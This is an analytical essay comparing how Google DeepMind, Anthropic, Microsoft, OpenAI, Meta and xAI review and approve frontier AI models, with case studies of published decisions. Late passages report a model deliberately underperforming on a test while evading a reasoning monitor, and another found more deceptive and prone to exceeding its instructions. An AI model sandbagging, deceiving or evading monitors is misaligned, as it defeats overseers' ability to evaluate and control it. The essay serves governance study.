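Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organisation, with "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" and procedures for escalating problems. The GovAI critique welcomes the lower thresholds and stronger security but calls this section thin, objecting that Google doesn't say who makes which decisions or what path an escalated problem would follow. Google also doesn't say who could stop a release or who would settle a dispute between teams.

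The power to approve also has limits, which depend on the type of risk:

- For misuse, it covers external deployment only. Google considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient to stop its own staff from misusing a model.
- For misalignment and for models that speed up AI research, it also covers "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to build security systems or automate research.
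- It doesn't cover further training. Google can go on developing a model without safeguards against misuse, as long as it considers the security around the model's weights adequate. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who stole them could run the model.)

Version 3.0 had applied its test to "large scale" internal deployment. A test based on risk is probably better, because a small team can do something dangerous with a capable model. It's also harder to apply than counting users, because someone has to judge whether a use is high-risk, and Google doesn't identify that person either.

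### A Gemini model near a threshold

Suppose Google has trained a new Gemini model and its staff think it may be close to the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm. This scenario is realistic because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity, though not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the card that Google published in February 2026.

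Staff must assess a new model's capabilities before its first external deployment, except for small, low-risk releases. They give it tools and extra computing power to estimate what people are likely to be able to do with it once it's in use. An updated version of an older model gets a full assessment only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. Google doesn't specify who decides whether they have, or who sets the alert threshold, which is slightly below the critical level so that a model doesn't reach that level between rounds of tests.

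When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level, consult internal and external experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Version 3.1 doesn't require a safety council to be involved at this stage, or anyone to approve the plan. Google's rule about consent applies only later, when the company wants to deploy the model.

This gap is more serious than it may appear, because the response plan can include moving the alert threshold. Google allows this if staff judge that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That might be reasonable, since an alert that triggers too early wastes time. But the same people could set the threshold, discover that their model had crossed it and then move it, without convincing anyone outside their team. Google may well have internal rules against this, but the framework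 doesn't contain any.

If further tests show that the model has reached the critical level after all, staff strengthen its refusals, monitor its use, check the identity of some users and fix the jailbreaks they find. They then assess the residual risk and write a safety case to support their assessment. They may consider how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI also considers competitors' releases, but it must publicly acknowledge lowering its requirements because of them. Google's framework has no such condition.

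Google may want a small group of outsiders to try a model before its general release. The exception for low-risk releases lets Google skip the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the residual risk, even when the model has already reached a threshold. Gemini 4 Argon had a staged release of this general kind. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld the model from the public and gave it a limited release. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. If a model released in stages has reached a threshold, the governance function has to judge its risk twice, and the second judgement is harder because a model that is safe enough for a few vetted testers may not be safe enough for everyone.

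Before its general release, the new Gemini model then needs the governance function to accept its residual risk and the Launch Review forum to approve it. One meeting can provide both decisions if the forum is the governance function, but Google hasn't explained which comes first if the two are separate. The framework's wording implies that the forum couldn't release a model whose risk another body had refused to accept. It's unclear from the wording whether Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, or a more senior Google executive could overrule either body.

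Product teams can now put the model into applications, which go through their own reviews. Google continues to monitor how people use the model. If an incident significantly changes the safety case, staff must send the updated safety case to the governance function, which may lead to a new risk assessment. The framework doesn't specify whether the governance function can order Google to withdraw the model. If Google finds that a model at a critical level poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

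The Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and the AGI Futures Council have no definite part in any of these steps. They may well take part in practice, and one of the first two may be the governance function. But no one could predict from their published remits alone when the new model would come before them.

### Is it better to divide the work?

The main reason to have several bodies is that each needs different expertise. Someone who can judge whether a research partnership fits Google's principles may not be able to tell whether a cybersecurity test brought out a model's full abilities. A single committee could include both kinds of people, but half of its members would have little to contribute to any given case. Legg's council can concentrate on AGI and recruit people who know it well.

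Separate bodies also protect long-term work from urgent work. A committee with a launch days away will spend its time on the launch and postpone questions about systems that may exist in three years. The AGI Safety Council doesn't face that pressure, so it can recommend safety measures long before there is a model to release, when researchers still have time to develop them.

Another advantage applies only if the bodies have different members. The Responsibility and Safety Council can work closely with a team on its safeguards, and people who had no part in that work can then judge the result at launch review. This would largely solve the problem of reviewers growing attached to plans they helped write. Google hasn't published the forum's membership, so outsiders can't tell whether it gets this benefit.

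However, a problem can go unreviewed because no body is clearly responsible for it. The most likely example is a powerful model that Google uses internally but doesn't plan to release. The Launch Review forum would have no launch to approve. The Responsibility and Safety Council might evaluate the project, and the AGI Safety Council might make recommendations, but each could reasonably assume the other was handling it. The framework requires consent only if the model has reached a relevant threshold and someone has classified its use as high-risk. A research team that underestimated its model could make a lot of progress before any of these bodies had to examine it.

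Reviewing models and products separately creates a similar difficulty. The forum that approves a model might assume that product reviewers will restrict what it can do, while the product reviewers assume that the forum has dealt with the most severe risks. Both assumptions are sensible, but together they could leave no one responsible for a dangerous combination of model and tools. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Google, but a written rule for passing concerns from one review to the next would make it less likely.

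Final responsibility is also harder to establish than at OpenAI, where one person makes the decision. After an accident at Google DeepMind, each body involved might truthfully place responsibility elsewhere. The councils could say they only gave advice, the Launch Review forum could say another body had accepted the risk, and that body could blame the evidence it received.

On balance, dividing review among several committees seems defensible, because Google DeepMind does a wide range of research and one committee would struggle to review all of it in depth. The bigger weakness is that Google doesn't publish the name of the body that decides, which it could do without merging any committees. Google might answer that general wording lets it reorganise without rewriting its safety policy each time, and that its employees know where to send their papers. That would be a reasonable defence of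 leaving out individual members' names, but it's much less convincing for the committee's name, because Google revises the framework at least once a year anyway.

If the Launch Review forum is the governance function, Google could confirm this in one sentence. It could add that the AGI Safety Council must give a written opinion on any model that reaches a misalignment threshold, including models used only by Google's staff. It would also need to name the executive who makes the decision if the council objects but the forum still wants to go ahead, since the published rules currently give the least guidance on that case.

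## Joint boards, single officers and executive review at other developers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together approve the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. The policy doesn't provide for a standing review committee. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board, and Microsoft also built a company-wide review system. Meta left the hardest decisions to senior executives, and xAI assigned each major risk to one person.

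### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the officer six duties:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how staff carry out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
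- deciding what the policy means in unclear cases
- proposing changes to it.

The power over contracts matters because a partnership can commit a company to supplying a model by a certain date, and delaying the model for safety would then break a promise to a customer. OpenAI's published rules give its Safety Advisory Group no comparable role.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post around the time of the policy's 2024 revision, according to AI Productivity. The company was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams. It's unclear whether Kaplan still holds the post. A co-founder is hard to push aside in an argument about a launch, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the research under review.

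Much of the officer's work concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of the company's public models and its riskier internal ones, and whether their benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for plans to develop or release models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of the directors.

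Anthropic also shares the unredacted final report with at least 200 employees. Critics can therefore expect the board to see their objections even if the two decision-makers reject them. In this respect, a single officer may pass on more disagreement than a committee whose chair can settle matters before anyone outside the committee hears of them.

The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Both have to approve, so presumably either can say no. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints or removes the officer, so nothing in it would stop a chief executive from replacing an officer who refused.

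Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis only when it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For other releases, the main safeguard is the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the policy doesn't set out what staff must submit. When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

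### The board, the Trust and the limits of the policy

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But they have to approve the Risk Report themselves if "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

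An extra check makes sense here because a company in a race can nearly always make this argument. OpenAI requires a public admission when it lowers its safeguards for such a reason, while Anthropic requires the consent of people outside management. However, Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" part, and an executive who wanted to avoid asking the board could justify the decision on other grounds. It's also unclear whether a launch between reports would have to wait for this approval.

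The Trust's separate consent matters because the directors it elects can lose a board vote. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats in October 2026, shortly before the company's public offering, but one of the four was vacant. The chief executive could break ties. If the three directors elected by the Trust had opposed the other three, the chief executive's side would have won the vote, but the Risk Report would still have needed the Trust's approval.

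The Trust can also ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not asked for one by the August 2026 report and urged it to do so next time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

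Relying on one officer is risky because that officer may be at fault. Anthropic staff can now report a breach to more than one person, including at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them.

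Some form of group review may support the officer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment. The company's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for an Executive Risk Council to oversee security, but version 3.4 of the policy mentions neither the council nor any similar group. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from the non-profit METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but they assess risks and don't approve launches.

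The Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds also leave out cyberattacks, one of the most pressing risks. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it assesses cyberattack risks under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian law and other legal requirements. An alarming result in a hacking test might therefore go through a different review process from one in a biology test.

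### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, meant to review models before either company released them. An in-house committee wasn't enough because both companies put the same models into their products. OpenAI could review a model carefully before adding it to ChatGPT and still find that Microsoft had released it first through Bing, its search engine.

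The best source on the board is a statement Microsoft (2023) wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before it was first released or deployed in another product. The review included "capability discovery", or looking for abilities that the developers might not know about. According to Microsoft, reviewers drew on its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for AI, and on OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. The two companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

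Microsoft didn't name the members in that statement or say how many came from each company. It called the process a review but didn't say whether the board's approval was required. Reporters wrote of the board's "clearance", which suggests that it was, but they may have used the word loosely. If both companies had to agree, either could have blocked the other's product, an unusual power for one business partner to give another.

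### Two disputes over whether models reached the board

Most of the evidence about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India comes from the press. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. In this account, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

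Microsoft initially denied the claim about GPT-4 and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* reported an earlier statement, from February 2023, in which a spokesperson told reporters that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. The statement could be true of the 2020 tests and still omit a later test with GPT-4. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 is also consistent with the press account, because the review could have come after the Indian test.

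The other dispute rests on sworn testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In May 2026, a court in Oakland, California, heard her recorded deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. That board was almost certainly the joint one with Microsoft, although Peters calls it OpenAI's own. *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, an article on TokenFeed, a less established site, adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the board reviewed the model anyway.

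Murati's testimony under oath deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, but it is still one person's memory of a private conversation. Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers used her evidence to attack Altman's credibility. Peters reports that Altman lied, while Futurism's *Under Oath* reports only that he "incorrectly" told Murati that the lawyers had cleared the model. Murati was well placed to know whether the statement was true, but less so to know whether Altman believed it. Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have answered this claim in public.

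Both disputes were about whether the board had to see a model at all. In India, Microsoft controlled the product and reportedly went ahead without the board. In Murati's account, the board might have missed a model because an executive was wrong about what the lawyers had said, and it saw the model only because she decided to check. Stronger voting rules wouldn't have helped in either case, because the board hadn't examined a model, objected and been overruled. Requiring written confirmation from the board itself before any exemption would probably have helped more, at least at OpenAI. In India, someone would also have needed the power to hold Microsoft to that requirement.

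It's unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have announced its closure, but under OpenAI's current rules, the company's releases go to its Safety Advisory Group.

### Company-wide review at Microsoft

Microsoft also has an internal system that covers far more than frontier models. Its best-known parts date from 2017 to 2019, and the company may have changed how they work together since then. Researchers, engineers and policy specialists on the Aether committee advise Microsoft's leaders on difficult AI questions. The Office of Responsible AI writes company-wide rules and runs the review of "sensitive uses". A use counts as sensitive if it could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, risk physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

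Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) opens with the title of a book chapter by the company's president, Brad Smith: "Don't ask what computers can do, ask what they should do." Sensitive-uses review follows that idea closely. Reviewers might allow a speech system in a product that reads books aloud but restrict the same technology in one that imitates real people. Even a small system can need review if it makes decisions about people's jobs or benefits.

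Reviewing sensitive uses of a product is a good way to catch harms that a test for biological weapons would miss. It's less suited to a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all the model's uses before release. It also relies on product teams to notice that a use is sensitive and report it, although a permanent office can train them and follow up in a way that a committee meeting once a month can't.

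### Senior executives at Meta and risk owners at xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta must stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophes described in the framework. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta doesn't release it until safeguards reduce the risk. Researchers inside and outside the company contribute evidence, but senior decision-makers at Meta review the assessment and decide. The framework doesn't include their names or positions.

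Executives can act on their own decisions because they control budgets and staff. They can delay a launch and fund another month of testing in the same meeting, but they also have the most to lose from the delay. An advisory committee at least produces a view that someone else has to reject, whereas executives who review their own plans may never write down the case against those plans.

xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had even less structure in its 2025 risk management framework. It planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each major area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and did not provide for a committee. Giving one person the job avoids the confusion of a large group, but xAI didn't clearly give risk owners the power to stop a release. They could be responsible for a risk without being able to do much about it.

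In the review of Anthropic's report, Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the people who make models more capable should also work on safety, but thinks a company still needs a dedicated department. That seems right, because an engineer who is responsible for safety along with everything else will usually put the launch first when someone asks about it every day. xAI may have changed its arrangements since joining SpaceX.

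### An unclear test result a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday. Testers have just finished an experiment in which novices tried to plan a difficult biology procedure, some with the model and others with only a search engine. The people using the model did somewhat better, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance. A larger experiment would take three weeks.

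Nobody can prove that the model is dangerous or that it's safe, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to persuade whom.

| Arrangement | Whom the launch team must persuade | Who can stop the launch | Who is answerable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's officer and chief executive | Both | Either, on the natural reading | Both, by title |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | The board, if the model reaches it | The board, if it has approval power | Unclear, since two companies are involved |
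| Microsoft's company-wide review | The reviewers, if the use is sensitive | The reviewers or senior leaders | Mainly the product's leaders |
| Meta's executive review | Senior decision-makers | The same people | The same people, whom Meta doesn't name |
| xAI's risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | The risk owner, at least on paper |

At Anthropic, the officer could withhold approval because the evidence isn't good enough, without showing that the model is dangerous. But the officer's standard has become less strict. From October 2024 until the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was far enough from the relevant threshold. Under the present policy, the company explains whether the benefits justify the risks, so the chief executive could accept that the result is worrying and still argue for release. That argument could be a good one if the model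 already had the safeguards Anthropic uses for models that might help novices make known weapons. Without those safeguards, it would be worth delaying release by three weeks.

The joint board would benefit from reviewers from another company, whose careers don't depend on the launch team. But their employer might be waiting to use the model. If both partners wanted to release it soon, two companies would press the board instead of one. If only one wanted to wait, the Indian episode suggests that the other might go ahead anyway.

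Microsoft's reviewers would first have to decide whether the search assistant needed their review, because it is not an obviously sensitive use, even if the underlying model has an alarming ability in biology. At Meta, the testers' best hope would be an executive willing to argue for a delay to colleagues who had planned around Tuesday. At xAI, a worried tester would know which risk owner to call, but the risk owner might then have to persuade Musk.

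In November 2026, Anthropic held back its latest model for six weeks and limited employees' use of it while it worked on safeguards, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. The concerns included hacking, which has no separate threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

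The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about the officer's influence. Amodei announced the decision, and Johnson's account doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief executive who wants to delay a launch can do so under any of these arrangements. The officer's approval matters most when the chief executive wants to go ahead, and there is no public example of an officer refusing in that situation.

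After an accident, investigators at Anthropic could establish who approved the model if the decision went through the Risk Report or left some other record. They might still not know whether anyone from security, legal or product had objected, since none of those departments is guaranteed a part in the decision. Anthropic could fix this and keep its single officer by requiring a small group from those departments to comment in writing before each major release. It could then send their comments to the board with the decision, as it already does with criticism of its Risk Reports.

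## What the published record shows of committee decisions

OpenAI credits its Safety Advisory Group by name with a handful of findings, and Google has published less about what its committees decided. More often, both companies write that "we" made a decision or deemed a model safe. "We" could mean a committee, the chief executive or a safety team, so this wording alone doesn't show that a committee made the decision.

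| Decision | Main evidence | Who made it public | Published part of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o released, May 2024 | About a week of tests for severe risks | OpenAI; the press reported the short testing | Recommended a risk rating |
| o3-mini rated Medium, early 2025 | Tests in four risk categories | OpenAI, in a system card | Recommended the rating |
| ChatGPT agent rated High for biology, July 2025 | Tests, expert trials, a Safeguards Report | OpenAI, in a system card | Recommended the rating and found the safeguards sufficient |
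| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High for cybersecurity, February 2026 | Three sets of hacking tests, a Safeguards Report | OpenAI, in a system card | Found the safeguards sufficient |
| Training paused, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, early tests of Astra | OpenAI, in blog posts and a briefing | None mentioned in the posts |
| Astra rated Critical for cybersecurity, September 2026 | Hacking tests, supervised attacks on real software | OpenAI, in a blog post and a briefing | None mentioned in the post |
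| Astra released, September 2026 | A Safeguards Report | OpenAI, in a system card | Made a recommendation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Alignment tests | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Unknown |
| AlphaFold's structures released, 2021 | Consultations with experts | DeepMind | Institutional Review Committee considered the release |
| Gemini 3 released, 2025 | Tests by Google and outsiders | Google | Approval by the Launch Review forum, by inference |

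### Findings that OpenAI credits to the group

GPT-4o was an early test of the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Employees had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In August it published a system card reporting that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended a rating of borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other risks. This shows that the group had a part in the process, but a rating published three months after the launch can't establish whether its members had enough time beforehand.

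In early 2025, the group recommended classifying o3-mini as Medium risk overall, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so the recommendation did not rule out a release.

The best-documented case is ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, from July 2025, the group recommended treating the release as High capability in biology and chemistry, and later found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI bases that finding on an internal Safeguards Report, but publishes only a summary because the full report could help attackers.

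The evidence for a High rating was mixed. None of the models tested beat the experts' consensus score of 80% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They thought it could save a trained biologist days of research, but its mistakes could set a moderately experienced attacker back by months. Outside testers at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier model.

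OpenAI chose the higher rating even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It did so because its previous models had already been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together cross it. This is the clearest published case of the group recommending more caution than the evidence strictly required. The wording varies, however. In the short web page that introduced the card, OpenAI wrote "We have decided" and did not mention the group.

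Readers also can't check most of what the group approved. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online commentary from the following week, objected that a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". That objection applies more to protections against theft of the model than to the model's refusals, which anyone can try to get past.

OpenAI then used the ruling as a precedent. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, it treated the main reasoning model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent". Once the group has accepted safeguards for one model, its next decision may involve little more than checking that the same safeguards still work.

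OpenAI extended its High label to cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model that was the first to pass the company's marks on all three of its hacking tests. Most of the improvement came in simulated networks, where the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. It did no better than the predecessor on competition-style puzzles, and it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI could have cited these weaker results as reasons to avoid the High label, but it applied the label because it couldn't rule out that the model was over the threshold.

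OpenAI uses "we" when explaining that rating, but it credits the group with finding the safeguards sufficient. It also mentions less visible decisions, in which the group and OpenAI's leadership reviewed earlier models' results and concluded that those models were below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, wasn't consistent enough in its attacks. Such findings deserve at least as much scrutiny as a High rating, since a model below the threshold doesn't need the extra safeguards. Wrongly rating a model below High may give attackers a dangerous tool, while wrongly rating one High wastes the company's money and annoys some customers.

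### Astra's rating, the training pauses and the release

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August and September 2026 were the most serious it had made under the framework. The company announced them in at least four publications, and only the last and longest mentions the group.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It based this on recent tests and "expert assessments", without identifying the experts. It then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The Safety Advisory Group probably took part, because the framework makes it responsible for findings about thresholds. But this is an inference, and the framework also lets leadership act without the group.

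OpenAI paused training for more than one reason. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to secure the research environments and extend monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once it had new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

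Neither post mentions the group. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, explained the pauses to reporters. A research department can stop its own experiments without asking an advisory committee, and after a break-in it should. OpenAI hasn't said who agreed to the restart, which is the more interesting question because by then there was time for a review.

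Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Glaese also presented the Critical rating to reporters on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, sets out the evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found a way to take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

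Irregular's results were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Someone therefore had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system outweighed the failures in Irregular's tests. In the card, OpenAI writes "we determined" and doesn't say who made that judgement.

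It is more specific about the release, stating that the internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This matches the framework's division of roles. The sentence most naturally means that the group also considered the safeguards sufficient, but it could describe a recommendation with conditions that leadership didn't adopt. The group doesn't appear in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter summary that more people are likely to have read.

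When testers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried this covertly. That is a serious problem for a committee that relies on test results, though Astra did this only when instructed to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had limited time and couldn't finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra when it worked as an agent. OpenAI disclosed both problems, but not how much weight the group gave them in its decision.

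### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-known case of OpenAI cancelling a release over safety. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped plans to launch the model in October. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recounts that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, was more deceptive than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

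The decision became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Work on the GPT-6.1 generation continued. OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions, and its *Safety* page lists a system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

The group's part in this is unknown. It may have found the safeguards insufficient, Jain's department may have stopped the model before sending the group a report, or leadership may have cancelled the launch after seeing the same test results. These cases would look the same from outside but would support very different conclusions about the group. In the second case, the group would have made no decision, and the cancellation would be evidence of a strong safety team.

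Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to judge how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied a strict standard to a borderline model or an ordinary standard to a very bad one.

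### AlphaFold and Gemini

DeepMind's account of AlphaFold is a rare published record of a committee, the company's Institutional Review Committee, considering a scientific release. Before publishing the system's predicted protein structures in 2021, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 experts in biology, security, ethics and safety, who considered whether the structures could help someone create a biological weapon, among other questions. DeepMind gave this account after the release had proved popular and successful, so it is better evidence that the review took place than that the committee would have stopped something the company's leaders badly wanted.

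Google publishes test results for Gemini but does not say who made the deployment decision. In its February 2026 progress report, Google says a separate report on Gemini 3 explains "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The evidence came from Google's own tests and from outside organizations such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute. Given its role, the Launch Review forum presumably approved Gemini 3. Google has not disclosed whether the forum asked for changes first.

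The two-week gap between the limited and general releases of Gemini 4 Argon, the newest major model, isn't evidence that a committee intervened. A committee could have refused general access until staff had improved the safeguards, but the gap could equally have been planned from the start.

### The cases that nobody publishes

In the OpenAI system cards described above, the company always followed the group's recommendations. This is unsurprising, because developers publish a system card when they release a model. If the group recommends against a release and leadership agrees, there is usually no card. If leadership overrules the group, OpenAI publishes a card but doesn't have to mention the disagreement.

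The cases that become public differ systematically from those that don't. A committee's refusal to approve a model is most likely to stay hidden when the company never announced the model or wanted it only for internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because OpenAI had already planned its launch. If a committee kept a research model from wider internal use, newspapers would probably never report it.

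Published approvals are therefore weak evidence. Once a company has decided to release a model, its system card would probably contain the same sentence about sufficient safeguards whether its committee examined every report closely or approved whatever it received. A precautionary High rating is better evidence, since it brings extra costs and restrictions that a purely obedient committee would have little reason to recommend. But the company may have wanted that rating itself, for example to protect itself from blame if something went wrong.

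### What would have happened without the committee?

Even a complete list of decisions wouldn't show how much the committee affected what the company did, because it wouldn't show what the company would have done without the committee.

The group recommended a High rating for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but leadership might well have chosen that rating without the group. By then OpenAI had spent more than a year on biological and chemical risks, and in June it had announced that its models were approaching the High threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. The training pauses might well have happened without the group too, since the Hugging Face break-in would have given any sensible company a reason to stop.

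However, the group may have influenced the work long before its formal recommendation. It approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and staff may have prepared stronger safeguards because they expected its members to ask for them. An outsider who compared only the recommendation with leadership's final decision would miss this influence.

A company could measure part of the committee's effect with little effort. Before the committee sees a case, staff would write down the rating they propose, the safeguards they consider sufficient and the release date they expect. Comparing this record with what later happened would show whether the committee regularly raised ratings or added safeguards. The comparison would miss any changes staff made in anticipation of the review, so it would give a minimum estimate of the effect.

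### Why a high approval rate proves so little

Two very different safety committees could each have approved 96 of the last 100 models submitted to them.

At the first company, 60 of the 100 models have adequate safeguards. The committee approves all 60, along with 36 of the 40 whose safeguards are inadequate. At the second company, staff know the committee's standards and fix most problems before they submit a model, so 96 models have adequate safeguards. The committee approves those and refuses the other four. Both committees approve 96% of models, but only the first approves any with inadequate safeguards.

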